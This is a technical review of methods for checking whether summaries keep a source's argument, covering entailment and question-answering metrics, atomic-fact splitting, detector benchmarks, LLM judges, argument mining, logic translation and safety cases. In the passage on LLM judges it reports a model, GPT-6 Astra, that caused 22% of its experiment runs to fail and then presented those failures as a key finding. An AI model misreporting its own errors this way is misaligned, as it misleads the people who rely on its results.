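AlignScore (2023) uses a single model trained on 4.7 million examples from 15 datasets, according to Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*.

Step 3 suits isolated facts better than reasoning. If a summary sentence combines a premise from page 2 with one from page 9, it may not be entailed by any single chunk, so a correct account of an inference can look unsupported. Step 4 can instead hide an error, because one false sentence in ten lowers the score by at most a tenth.

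Question-answering metrics test the same thing indirectly. QAGS (2020) generates questions from the summary, answers each one from the summary and again from the source, and lowers the score when the answers differ. QuestEval adds questions generated from the source and checks whether the summary can answer them. This second part, which Scialom and colleagues call recall, is

Recall = Σ *W*(*q*) · *A*(*q*) / Σ *W*(*q*)

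where *A*(*q*) is the estimated probability that the summary contains an answer to question *q*, and *W*(*q*) is the question's importance.

Recall can expose a dropped caveat. The question "What did nobody test for?" can be answered from the notice but not from a summary that omits lead. How much the omission lowers the score depends on *W*, which Scialom and colleagues trained on the questions that human-written news summaries tend to answer. If those summaries usually left out caveats, *W* will give questions about caveats little weight. QuestEval also takes all its answers from names and nouns, so it never generates a question whose answer is "probably" or "only if".

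### The two directions of entailment

The invention check tests whether the source entails the summary, and the omission check tests whether the summary entails each of the source's key statements. The two checks can give very different results for the same summary, such as this one of the notice: "The filter is changed monthly, so the water is safe to drink."

The summary makes two statements, that the filter is changed monthly and that the water is safe to drink. The notice contains both, so the invention check gives 2 out of 2. The omission check starts from the notice's six statements:

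| Statement in the notice | Does the summary entail it? |
|---|---|
| If the filter is changed monthly and the intake is free of algae, the water is safe to drink | No |
| The filter is changed monthly | Yes |
| The intake was clear at the last inspection | No |
| The water is safe | Yes |
| Lead was not tested for | No |
| Algae can return between inspections (objection) | No |

That is 2 out of 6. The summary omits a linked premise, the caveat, the rule and the objection, but these omissions don't affect its score on the invention check.

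A full text entails its own parts, so a summary that only omits material always passes an invention check. An overstatement can pass the omission check instead. "The water is certainly safe" entails "the water is safe", so only the invention check can detect the change. Dropping a condition has a similar effect to overstating, even though it removes something. "The water is safe if the filter is changed monthly" applies to every case that the committee's rule covers and to others besides. If both are strict rules, the looser one entails the committee's and so passes the omission check.

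The two halves of QuestEval show the same division. The half that starts from the summary correlated at 0.47 with expert ratings of consistency, but only 0.22 with ratings of relevance (how well the summary selects what is important). The half that starts from the source correlated at 0.31 with consistency and 0.38 with relevance. Some recent evaluations, including *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), run both checks.

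### What splitting does to "if", "because" and "unless"

Many current metrics split a text into atomic facts before checking it. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, define an atomic fact as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. The score is the share of a text's atomic facts that a trusted source supports:

FActScore = supported facts / all facts

FActScore was developed on biographies, with Wikipedia as the trusted source, and ChatGPT at the time scored 58%. Checking units smaller than sentences helped because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The metric weights every fact equally and doesn't check for omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less. MiniCheck (2024) makes the verification step cheaper. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that this small model, trained on synthetic examples to judge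 whether a document supports a claim, matched GPT-4 at the task.

Splitting a summary into separate facts makes it easy to find a wrong name or date. It is less suitable for checking an argument, because a statement is a premise only in relation to a conclusion, and splitting instructions typically call for facts that stand alone. The prompt in *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) includes the instruction to "keep each fact independent and self-contained", and the one in *FactReasoner* (2025) calls for "a singular piece of information" in each statement.

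Splitting "The water is safe because the filter is changed monthly" into separate facts gives two, both supported by the notice, but loses the claim that one is the reason for the other. Swapping the reason and the conclusion would give the same two facts and therefore the same score.

"If" causes a different problem, because a conditional asserts neither of its parts. A splitter that breaks up the committee's rule produces "The intake is free of algae", which the rule states only as a condition. To avoid this, the splitter has to keep the whole conditional as one fact. *NLI under the Microscope* would require this, since its instruction is to list only what the sentence entails. With "unless", the splitter can lose the exception, shortening "The water is safe unless it contains lead" to "The water is safe", which the notice supports.

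These problems follow from the definition of an atomic fact, which doesn't tell us how often splitters make such mistakes in practice. They do make some. In *NLI under the Microscope*, a version of GPT-4o wrongly discarded at least one valid fact in 6 of 50 examples. *TriQua* (2026) has its splitter use labels for qualifiers, which could give it a place to record a condition or exception. Another remedy is to list the inference as a separate item, such as "The committee's reasons for calling the water safe are the filter and the intake together." A summary that reverses the inference or mentions only the filter would then fail on that item.

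Without such an item, even a checker that always judged entailment correctly would miss some of the seven errors from the water example. The table shows which errors it could detect, treating "must be clear" as equivalent to "was clear" for the reversed inference.

| Error | Invention check, whole sentences | Invention check, after splitting | Omission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped linked premise | No | No | Yes |
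| Dropped condition | Yes | Only if the fact keeps its "if" | No |
| Dropped caveat | No | No | Yes |
| Raised certainty | Yes | Only if the fact keeps "certainly" | No |
| Widened scope | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reversed inference | Yes | No | No |
| Dropped objection | No | No | Yes |

### Tests with planted errors

Real checkers sometimes misjudge entailment, and a planted-error test measures how often. The tester takes a correct summary, inserts one known distortion, and counts how often the checker flags it. The tester also runs the correct version through the checker, because one that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

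Faujdar and Kadvani's *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) tested detectors light enough to run on a laptop, using HaluEval, a benchmark in which ChatGPT wrote plausible but false summaries of news articles. BERTScore, which here compared summaries directly with the source, flagged 99% of the false summaries but also nearly all the correct ones, so only 49% of its flags were right.

A fairer figure is the probability that a detector rates a random false summary as more suspicious than a random correct one, where 0.5 is chance. ROUGE, BERTScore, an embedding method, a small entailment model and a combination of the last two all scored between 0.47 and 0.57. The set-up partly explains these low scores, because the entailment model received only the first 800 characters of articles with a median length of 3,458. When Faujdar and Kadvani split the articles into chunks, as SummaC does,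 the same model scored 0.68, but this took about twenty times as many model calls.

A detection rate also depends on which errors the tester planted. HaluEval's false summaries contain small factual edits. In *CHI*, Katwe and colleagues damaged reference summaries by swapping numbers and inverting relations. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined errors that the labels in four benchmarks had missed and found unsupported content, substituted names and attributes, distorted events, overstatement and wrong attribution. None of these lists includes a dropped premise, caveat or objection.

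Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) write in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that current methods catch coarse errors, such as a swapped name or an inserted "not", but that shifted quantities, causal reversals and changes in the order of events are still hard to detect reliably. They present this as an open challenge, citing a 2023 paper, and did not measure detection rates themselves. A causal reversal is different from a reversed inference. If a summary changes "The lawn is wet, so it rained" to "It rained, so the lawn is wet", it reverses the inference, but rain is still the cause.

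The seven rewritten summaries of the water notice could be a template for a better test. It would need many examples of each type of error, along with harmless paraphrases as controls. It should also report a separate detection rate for each type of error, because a single overall rate could be fairly high even if the checker missed every dropped caveat.

### How well the best detectors do

Models still invent content when they summarize documents. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard by the company Vectara that tests models on this task. Hallucination rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% for the latest models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

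The main public ranking of detectors is LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each with a source document and a human label. It uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a detector accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Random guessing gives 50%. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson's GauntletScore and a model called nimble-v4-max shared the best score of 79.5%, with no statistically meaningful difference between them. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they froze the system before the test and released its answer to every claim, so others can check the score.

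GauntletScore asks three models questions and combines their answers. One of them, a general-purpose frontier model, did about as well alone when asked a single question about each claim. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 79.6% and the full system scored 80.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

Four of the datasets consist of summaries, and GauntletScore's results on them vary widely.

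| Dataset | Correct claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| News, several sentences (AggreFact-CNN) | 95% | 58% |
| News, one sentence (AggreFact-XSum) | 65% | 85% |
| Interviews (TofuEval-MediaSum) | 91% | 58% |
| Meetings (TofuEval-MeetingBank) | 88% | 73% |

On AggreFact-CNN, 57 of 558 claims were unsupported, and GauntletScore caught 33 of them, the best result on the leaderboard for that dataset. It also rejected about 25 correct claims, so just over half of its rejections were right. A claim that passed still had about a 5% chance of being unsupported, compared with 10% before the check. On one-sentence summaries, which paraphrase heavily, the system rejected about a third of the correct claims. Lay explanations also paraphrase heavily, so a checker may wrongly reject many of their claims too.

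The benchmark tests only for invented claims, because every claim in it comes from the text being checked. A detector with a perfect score could still miss every omission. Hobbs and Hinson also switched off the part of their system that checks causal claims, so the result doesn't show how well that part works.

### Annotators who accept mostly correct summaries

A detector's score also depends on the human labels. By the usual definition, a summary is unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported, but many benchmarks record only one overall label for each summary. Zhang and colleagues asked whether annotators apply this strict definition or accept a mostly correct summary.

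Five language models labelled every sentence in four benchmarks as supported (1) or unsupported (0). The researchers then combined each summary's labels in two ways. The minimum follows the strict rule and the mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. The mean correlated better with the overall label for all five models on two benchmarks, AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two. The gaps were modest. For the largest model on AggreFact-Other, the correlation was 0.24 for the mean and 0.19 for the minimum.

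Errors by the judging model could also explain the pattern, because one mistake can change the minimum from 1 to 0 but only slightly changes the mean. Zhang and colleagues tested this by labelling 492 sentences by hand. According to their proof, the models' error rates were too low to account for the pattern. They also looked at summaries labelled faithful in which all five models had flagged an unsupported sentence. On manual review, 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported.

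The HaluEval result is weaker evidence about annotators than it seems. ChatGPT was instructed to write the false summaries, so the labels record how each summary was produced rather than someone's overall impression. AggreFact-Other is a better test. All five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of its summaries labelled faithful, and 22 of the 28 flagged sentences that the researchers reviewed contained errors.

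If annotators average across sentences, a detector can rise in the rankings by being equally lenient. This is a problem for arguments because one reversed inference can make a summary wrong even when its other nine sentences are correct. Using only the minimum score doesn't fully solve the problem, because the minimum is sensitive to the detector's mistakes. In Faujdar and Kadvani's test with chunks, the mean separated true from false summaries better than the minimum did, 0.68 to 0.63. A checker can report both scores, and a person can read the lowest-scoring sentence.

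### Biases of LLM judges

Unlike the older metrics, an LLM judge can be prompted to check whether a caveat is missing or an inference has changed. But judges have their own biases. Besides scoring a text partly on its position, they tend to give higher scores to fluent, generic writing and to text that resembles their own output. They also tend to anchor on earlier scores.

Models can also misinterpret their own mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested several models on its staff's regular tasks. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

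Liu and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rank human-written summaries against summaries by all five models. They excluded each model's verdict on its own summary because earlier research had found that models overrate text like their own. The model judges preferred the human summary to each model's in 70% to 95% of cases, and human raters did so in 66% to 90%. Both groups rated human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while the models' summaries did relatively better on coherence. When the researchers included the models' verdicts on their own summaries, some of the comparisons between humans and models reversed.

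So the model that wrote a summary shouldn't be its only judge. Excluding it doesn't remove biases that several models share, perhaps because they learned from similar text. Requiring models to agree can also let more unsupported claims through. GauntletScore counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. On the sample of 2,992 claims, it caught 77.5% of the unsupported ones, while its strictest model alone caught 79.5%, but it wrongly rejected fewer correct claims. For a safety argument, a missed distortion may do more harm than an unnecessary second look, so it may be better to have a person check the summary if any model objects.

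## How is an argument's structure recovered from a text?

Checking whether a summary has lost a premise or reversed an inference requires first identifying the source's premises and what each one supports. Few texts state this explicitly. A person can reconstruct the argument by hand, an argument mining program can extract it, or a language model can translate it into formulas for a theorem prover, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows. All three methods involve interpretation, and a mistake affects every later comparison. For example, if the reconstruction omits a premise, comparing the summary with it won't reveal that the summary omits the premise too.

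### Reconstruction by hand

Brun and Betz (2016), in *Analysing practical argumentation*, describe how to turn an argumentative text into a numbered list of premises with a conclusion. The analyst deletes digressions, rewords unclear statements, puts the parts in a standard order and adds what is missing. For the water committee's notice, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Find the conclusion. It helps to put the main argument in your own words first, for example "The water is safe because it meets the committee's two conditions." Words such as "therefore" are useful clues but not reliable ones, because what makes a sentence a conclusion is its role in the text.
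2. List the premises. The analyst looks for statements that would support the conclusion and writes each as a sentence that makes sense alone. This gives P1 (the rule), P2 (the filter) and P3 (the last inspection).
3. Supply implicit premises. A simple starting point is "If P1, P2 and P3 are true, the water is safe." That would make the argument valid, but it doesn't explain the connection. A more informative candidate is P4: "If the intake was clear at the last inspection, it is free of algae now."
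4. Test the inference. The analyst tries to imagine a situation in which every premise is true and the conclusion false. Without P4 this is easy, because algae may have grown back yesterday. With P4, and with P1 as a strict rule, there is no such situation.

Analysts rarely go through these steps just once and in order. When a test fails, they often have to go back and look for a missing premise, or sometimes a missing conclusion. One of Brun and Betz's examples is Peter Singer's dilemma about animal experiments in psychology. If the animal is not like us, there is no reason for the experiment, and if it is like us, we ought not to do to it what would be outrageous if done to one of us. Singer's passage stops there, so the analyst has to add that one or the other must hold.

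If the only premise that would rescue an argument is one its author would reject, charity does not justify adding it, and the analyst should call the argument weak. But it is harder to be sure that an argument is invalid than that it is valid, because a single proof establishes validity, while an analyst may fail to find a proof that exists. Many arguments also claim only to give good reasons for their conclusions, so strict validity is too high a standard for them.

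That last problem can distort a reconstruction. Brun and Betz reconstruct a case for nuclear power from a debating handbook, which said it was "hard to see how" alternative energy sources would meet growing needs. They turn this into the premise that alternative sources cannot meet those needs. The stronger premise makes the argument deductively valid, but it is more certain than the handbook's claim. Someone checking a summary against this reconstruction might mark "hard to see how" as an error, even though it is the handbook's wording.

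### Why two careful readers can disagree

The analyst has to balance charity against accuracy, since every added premise moves the reconstruction further from the author's words. The right balance depends on the purpose. In *A Dialogic Exercise*, a dialogue about charity, Charmides wants the best case for the conclusion and feels free to add evidence, which is also known as steelmanning. Lysis wants to know how well the arguer's own premises support the conclusion. A person checking a summary should take Lysis's approach, because a faithful summary would look defective next to a strengthened version of the source.

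Readers with the same purpose can still disagree about an argument's structure. In *Content Analysis of Argumentation Structures*, a dissertation defended in 2024, Cacean traces this to three kinds of ambiguity. Readers may disagree about which passages belong to the argument and what role each plays. One reader may find a single argument in a passage where another finds several. Readers may also agree on the statements but disagree about what each one supports or attacks.

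An example of the last kind is the objection, from the nuclear power debate, that people in the 1950s expected electricity too cheap to meter, yet taxpayers still subsidise nuclear energy. Brun and Betz point out that this could support the claim that nuclear power stations cost too much, cast doubt on an argument for nuclear power, or count directly against expanding it, and that it might do all three.

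The water notice can also be read in two ways. The villager's point that algae can return attacks the inference from the last inspection to today if P4 stays implicit, but it attacks the premise P4 if the analyst writes it down. Brun and Betz prefer to write implicit premises down, but neither diagram is a mistake.

Stricter rules would remove some of these differences. Cacean argues that they can't remove them all, because charity requires choosing the most plausible premise, and people with different background knowledge find different premises plausible. A reader who knows that algae can return within two days may hesitate to attribute P4 to the committee and may instead supply "The intake usually stays clear between inspections", which supports only the conclusion that the water is probably safe.

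Cacean therefore proposes to measure the disagreement. Several trained people analyse each text, and a statistical test estimates whether two texts differ by more than the usual variation between readers. The same idea would suit summaries. If five people reconstruct the source's argument and five reconstruct the summary's, the difference between the two groups matters only if it is larger than the differences within each group. The calculations are demanding, though, and Cacean leaves a practical version to later research.

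### The stages of argument mining

Reconstruction by hand suits a single important text, such as a popular argument about AI risk, but it's too slow for thousands of summaries. Argument mining automates the work. The system that Pirozelli and colleagues described in May 2026 gives a language model a separate prompt for each stage of the reconstruction. In one of their examples, a college teacher will have to pass all the students because those who fail would drop out, and the board doesn't want to lose their fees. The teacher might not have to if academic merit came first, but the director has said that financial balance is the absolute priority.

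1. Finding the argumentative passages. The model lists the statements that contribute to the argument. It can also merge statements that repeat each other and replace words such as "they" with what they refer to.
2. Labelling the components. The model picks out the main conclusion, here that the teacher must pass all the students. The other statements become candidate premises.
3. Linking them. The model looks for statements that support or attack the conclusion, then repeats the search for each statement it has found. The program blocks loops, so a conclusion can't end up supporting its own premise. A further check tries to place any statement that is still unconnected. Some researchers study the linking of statements by itself, for example in European Parliament debates.
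4. Telling linked premises from convergent ones. The model judges whether premises at the same level support the conclusion jointly or separately. In the diagram, linked premises meet at an extra point before reaching the conclusion.
5. Supplying implicit premises. In the college example, the model added that a board anxious about fees will take steps to stop students failing, and that the teacher has to follow the board's priorities.

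The system can also classify attacks and remove arrows that seem redundant. If A supports B and B supports C, it deletes any direct arrow from A to C. This makes the diagram tidier, but it can delete a real second line of support when A would count in favour of C even if B were false.

### How accurate is the mining system?

Pirozelli and colleagues tested the full system on 42 short arguments from a textbook by Marcus Sacrini, which includes his own diagrams. The arguments average 332 characters, or about 55 words.

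| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding components | 80% of the system's components matched the textbook, and it found 73% of the textbook's |
| Identifying the main conclusion | 92.5% correct |
| Linking components | 81% correct |
| Telling linked from convergent premises | 2.85 out of 3 |
| Supplying implicit premises | 2.86 out of 3 |
| Completeness of the whole graph | 2.96 out of 3 |
| Faithfulness of the whole graph | 2.92 out of 3 |

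The 81% for links excludes arguments where the system and the textbook shared fewer than two components, so it leaves out some of the worst cases. The scores out of 3 are ratings by two people, who could accept a graph that differed from the textbook's. This helps explain why the system scored almost full marks for completeness despite finding only 73% of the textbook's components. It often combined two of the textbook's components into one.

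Some of the published graphs suggest that the ratings for implicit premises were generous. For an argument about thieves who escaped without a guard seeing them, the system added four overlapping premises about how alert a well-trained guard would be. One of them, that such guards "do not sleep on duty", is stronger than the text, which said only that it was "highly unlikely" that the guard had been asleep. In another graph, the system added the same sentence twice. It did better with David Hume's argument that nobody can demonstrate any being's existence, where it supplied a premise the argument needs, that we can conceive of every being as existing.

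The results also varied considerably between runs. Pirozelli and colleagues suggest generating several graphs and choosing the most coherent one. That might work well for understanding a text, but it's risky for checking a summary, because the most coherent graph may be one where the model has filled a gap in the argument.

The researchers also ran a simpler version, without the optional stages, on abstracts of medical trials and on student essays. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds. The last row is for a system that Morio and colleagues published in 2022.

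| Task | Trial abstracts | Student essays |
|---|---|---|
| Finding components | 60 | 33 |
| Linking the components it found | 21 | 0.4 |
| Linking the correct components, supplied by the researchers | 52 | 23 |
| Linking by the 2022 system | 40 | 56 |

The first two rows understate the system's performance because a component counts only if it matches the annotators' version exactly. When Pirozelli and colleagues accepted looser matches, with a similarity of at least 0.6, the scores for finding components rose to about 68 for the abstracts and 82 for the essays. They conclude that the main difficulty is matching the annotators' boundaries.

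That can explain at most part of the result on the essays, because even when given the correct components, the system scored only 23 on links, well below the 2022 system. The essays are much longer than the textbook arguments, so they have many more possible links. On the abstracts, the researchers present their system's score of 52, against 40 for the 2022 system, as an improvement on earlier work, but the comparison favours their system because the 2022 system had to find its own components.

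Neither dataset marks implicit premises or distinguishes linked premises from convergent ones, so the evidence that the system can do either comes only from the 42 short texts. A checker needs to do both to judge whether an omission breaks an argument.

### Models that learn datasets instead of arguments

A model that scores well on one collection of texts may not score well on another. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested four models on 17 datasets, including essays, debates, medical abstracts and tweets. The models only had to decide whether a sentence is argumentative, which is the first stage of mining. All four belong to the BERT family, which predates today's chatbots and learns such a task from labelled examples.

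The best models averaged an F1 score of 0.79, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, when their training and test sentences came from the same dataset. When the researchers trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, 97% of the results fell below 0.79, and 62% fell below 0.65.

To see what the models had learned, Feger and colleagues deleted punctuation and function words such as "the", "because" and "against", about half of all the words. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". If the models relied on the wording that connects reasons to conclusions, their scores should have fallen sharply. Across datasets, the average scores of three of the models fell by 0.02 or less, but these scores were already not far above guessing and had little room to fall. Within a single dataset, where the results are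 more informative, scores ended up only about 0.07 to 0.12 below the best original ones, which suggests that the models relied heavily on topic words.

Results were very different on one dataset, where argumentative sentences had been selected by searching for five markers, including "so", "if" and "but". The best model scored 0.96 on the original sentences, but no model scored above 0.59 after the markers were removed. So a model can also score well by detecting connectives alone, regardless of what they connect.

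Some of the drop between datasets occurs simply because their creators defined arguments differently. Some looked for claims, others for conclusions or for any sentence that takes a side. Training on many datasets at once raised average scores on an unseen dataset to 0.63–0.66, from 0.56–0.61 after training on only one. The study didn't test large language models, which may depend less on such shortcuts. The results from Pirozelli and colleagues are still a reason for caution, because their system's performance also varied greatly with the type of text.

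The field has no standard set of stages either. Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla (2026), in *Designing and Analysing Argument Mining Pipelines*, reviewed 164 studies and found that the stages differ in name, function and use. They call the review preliminary, and they used GPT-4 to select the studies by abstract. The review compares the designs of systems but not their accuracy, so a user can't choose a system from it.

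Some systems recover an argument's structure in several steps, while others produce the whole structure at once. Bhargava and colleagues note that multi-step systems take more engineering but let people inspect the results of each step. If a premise is missing from the final graph, the user can see whether the system didn't detect it or detected it but didn't link it. With either design, the checker should run the source and the summary through the same system with the same settings. Otherwise, the two graphs may differ because the two runs used different definitions of a premise.

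### Translating the water argument into logic

A graph shows which statements are supposed to support the conclusion, but not whether they do. Formal logic can test that. Let *F* stand for "the filter is changed monthly", *C* for "the intake was clear at the last inspection", *A* for "the intake is free of algae" and *S* for "the water is safe to drink". The symbol ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

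- P1: (*F* ∧ *A*) → *S*
- P2: *F*
- P3: *C*
- P4 (implicit): *C* → *A*
- Conclusion: *S*

P3 and P4 imply *A*. Together with P2, this gives *F* ∧ *A*, and P1 then gives the conclusion, *S*. A theorem prover can confirm this by deriving a contradiction from the premises and "not *S*".

Without P3, the conclusion can't be proved, because the remaining premises could all be true while it is false. For example, the committee might change the filter monthly, but the last inspection found algae, the algae are still there and the water is unsafe. P2 is true in this case. P1 and P4 are also true, because each is a conditional whose condition isn't met. The prover would therefore correctly flag a summary without P3 as breaking the argument.

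Deleting P4 has the same effect, and the committee never wrote P4 down, so a literal translation of the notice would fail too. The checker has to get the source's proof to work before testing the summary. Otherwise, the checker may blame the summary for a gap in the original.

The prover can detect a dropped linked premise, a widened scope or a reversed inference, but it misses several other errors a summary can make. If the summary drops the condition about algae, P1 becomes *F* → *S* and the proof gets easier. Deleting the caveat about lead or the villager's objection doesn't affect the proof, because it uses neither. These formulas have no symbol for "certainly", so the prover can't detect when a summary overstates the original's certainty. The method also treats P1 as a strict rule, though the committee more plausibly meant it as a rule of thumb.

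### A valid proof of the wrong argument

Researchers now use language models to translate the text into formulas, and the prover does the reasoning. Most of this work uses first-order logic, which can also express "all" and "some" and describe relations between things. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites several studies in which combining a model with a prover worked better than asking a model to solve multi-step logic problems directly.

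But the prover has access only to the formulas. Suppose the model treats "clear at the last inspection" and "free of algae" as equivalent and uses *A* for both. The premises become (*F* ∧ *A*) → *S*, *F* and *A*, and the proof succeeds without P4. Every step is valid, but the translation has hidden the gap the villager pointed out, so the proof doesn't show whether the notice's own premises are enough.

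Suppose instead that the model writes "or" for "and" in P1. The conclusion then follows from the filter alone, even without P3. For the full argument, including P4, the prover reaches the right verdict, that the water is safe, from both the correct and the incorrect translation. Brunello and colleagues warn that most studies judge a translation by whether the prover reaches the expected verdict, a test that wrong formulas can pass. Studies use this test because experts take a long time to write correct reference formulas.

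Comparing a translation with a reference formula can also be unfair, because a sentence can have several good translations. The survey gives three for "Every student passed some exam". The first treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam, the second uses a single property, "passed some exam", and the third introduces grades. All three can be correct, but the second can't express which exam a student passed. The best choice depends on which details the rest of the argument depends on. In the water argument, one symbol for a clear intake would be enough if it didn't matter when somebody looked.

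### Checking the translation itself

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, list the mistakes that language models commonly make when they translate. They confuse "all" with "some", lose or add a "not", use the wrong connective, omit premises or insert clauses that the text doesn't support. A second language model might catch these mistakes, but it might also share them. Their system instead checks each sentence with a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand:

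1. The grammar produces the possible readings of the sentence. "Every student read a book", for example, may mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book or other.
2. A program turns each reading into a formula by fixed rules.
3. A solver tests whether the language model's formula is logically equivalent to any of them.
4. If one matches, the system certifies the translation. It rejects the translation only if it has searched all the readings and none matches. In unclear cases, it gives no verdict.

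Allowing several readings is important because a sentence can have more than one legitimate interpretation. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of sentences did. When they used the system to screen translations for reasoning problems, every answer that came through was correct, though this counts only the problems the system answered. The system can also help repair rejected translations. Language models fixed 4.8% of them without its feedback, 22.8% with it, and 62.6% when it also showed the closest acceptable reading, though showing that reading comes close to giving away the answer.

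Three of the four test sets consist mostly of short, artificial facts and rules. Ordinary arguments have longer sentences and use words such as "probably" that this kind of logic can't express, so the system would probably abstain more often on them. A certificate shows only that the formula matches some reading of the sentence, which may not be the one the author intended.

Another approach is to translate the formulas back into English. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) does this with fixed rules, then measures how close the new sentence's embedding is to the original's. In one example, a formula left out the building that an action affected, so the new sentence left it out too, which exposed the error. Fixed rules have an advantage here because a language model might fill in the missing building when translating back. The embedding comparison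 is weaker because, as Clark and Katz point out, similar sentences need not be equivalent.

These checks work on one sentence at a time. They can confirm that a formula matches "The intake was clear at the last inspection", but not that the sentence is a premise or that the argument also needs P4. Somebody still has to reconstruct the argument before a proof can establish much about it.

### Safety cases that state their own structure

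Some authors do most of this work in advance. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The diagram uses a different shape for each role:

- goals, which are the claims
- strategies, which explain how lower goals support a higher one
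- solutions, which point to evidence
- contexts, assumptions and justifications, which record the background to a claim or a strategy

In this notation, "The water is safe to drink" would be the top goal. The strategy would be to show that the water meets both conditions in the committee's rule. Two goals would appear below the strategy, one about the filter, with the maintenance log as evidence, and one about the intake, with the inspection report as evidence. The committee could record P4 as an assumption and note in a context box that "safe" does not cover lead. A checker could then compare a summary with the diagram box by box, without guessing what supports what.

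The reader still has to do some interpretation. An author can put two claims in one box or leave an assumption out. The arrows don't show whether several goals support a higher one jointly or separately, so the author has to explain that in the strategy. The diagram may also omit objections, although the 2021 version of the standard added a way to draw them. It records only how the authors think their argument works. If the committee forgot to include P4, its diagram would have the same gap as its notice.

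## How can the argument in a summary be scored against the argument in its source?

Once a checker has laid out the source's argument, the simplest way to score a summary is to count how many of the argument's statements it keeps. The checker can also compare the balance of support and opposition in the two texts, or the links between their premises and conclusions.

### Argument Representation Coverage

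Elaraby and Litman built Argument Representation Coverage (ARC) for long documents in which people have already marked the important argumentative passages. In legal opinions, each marked passage has one of three roles: issue (the legal question), reason or conclusion. The scoring has four steps:

1. GPT-4o splits each marked passage into atomic facts.
2. An entailment model discards any fact that the passage doesn't support. One passage read "The father applied to have the mother cited for contempt for denial of access." GPT-4o correctly extracted that he applied to have her cited for contempt, but also that he "applied for denial of access", which the filter removed.
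3. An LLM judge labels each remaining fact as supported by the summary, missing from it or contradicted by it.
4. A supported fact counts as 1 and any other as 0. The program averages the facts within each passage, then averages the passages.

In symbols, with δ(*f*) as the 1 or 0 for fact *f*:

ARC(*passage*) = Σ δ(*f*) / number of facts in the passage

ARC(*summary*) = Σ ARC(*passage*) / number of passages

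Averaging in two stages gives every passage the same weight, however many facts it contains. Suppose the source has a reason containing four facts and a caveat containing one. A summary that loses one fact from the reason scores (¾ + 1) / 2 = 0.875, while a summary that loses the caveat scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. So the method can detect the loss of a short but important statement if an annotator marked it. The legal roles include no category for caveats, so an annotator would have to mark a caveat as part of a reason or conclusion.

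### What the models left out

Elaraby and Litman tested eight open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In the Canadian legal opinions, 7.66% of the text is argumentative, compared with 66.51% of the human-written reference summaries. On a sample of 100 cases, the best model, Qwen-2.5-14B, scored 0.677 and the human summaries scored 0.986.

The human summaries' score is mainly a check that the method works, because the reference summaries appear to determine which legal arguments count as important. The computer graphics papers allow a fairer comparison, because annotators rated the importance of the papers' sentences separately from the summaries. On these papers, the human summaries scored 0.838 and the best model scored 0.799. The models had a small advantage because their target length matched the longest of three human summaries.

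Omissions far outnumbered contradictions. In Qwen-2.5-14B's legal summaries, the judge labelled 35.7% of the facts missing and 2.0% contradicted. The weakest model missed 56.3% and contradicted 4.6%. The two labels can overlap. In one published example, the judge called a fact contradicted because the summary had left out a comparison with earlier work, which is an omission. But contradictions were so rare that reclassifying some would not change the overall result.

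The models also covered conclusions better than issues and reasons, even when the researchers compared passages of similar length. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on Korean court cases, includes a summary with this problem. It correctly reported that a contract was void because the plaintiff lacked decision-making capacity, but it left out the lower court's reasoning and the Supreme Court's rebuttal. Qwen3.5-9B accepted the summary, although experts had labeled it a failure.

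Elaraby and Litman told four of the models to focus on the key arguments, but coverage rose in only two of eight comparisons, both on legal texts. All the models in the study are small and date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

### Does ARC agree with experts?

Two legal experts rated 90 summaries from 1 to 4 on how well they covered the argument. The researchers removed three summaries on which the ratings differed by more than one point. On the other 87, ARC's correlation with the experts' average rating was 0.593. The correlation was 0.549 for FActScore, which the researchers adapted to check the source's arguments against the summary, and 0.539 for the best version of ROUGE.

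With 87 summaries, the 95% confidence interval for ARC's correlation of 0.593 runs roughly from 0.44 to 0.71, so its lead over the other two metrics could be due to chance. Replacing GPT-4o with a smaller DeepSeek reasoning model as the judge raised ARC's correlation to 0.638, so the choice of judge mattered about as much as the choice of metric. ARC also shows which parts of the argument the summary omitted and which it misstated, which is a stronger reason to use it than its higher correlation.

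### When one missing premise breaks the argument

An average gives partial credit even when a summary has lost a linked premise and the conclusion no longer follows.

Man, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *KEEP-Bench*, use an all-or-nothing score instead. Let *z* be 1 for each required statement that survives and 0 for each that doesn't. The score for a text is the product

*z*₁ × *z*₂ × … × *z*ₙ

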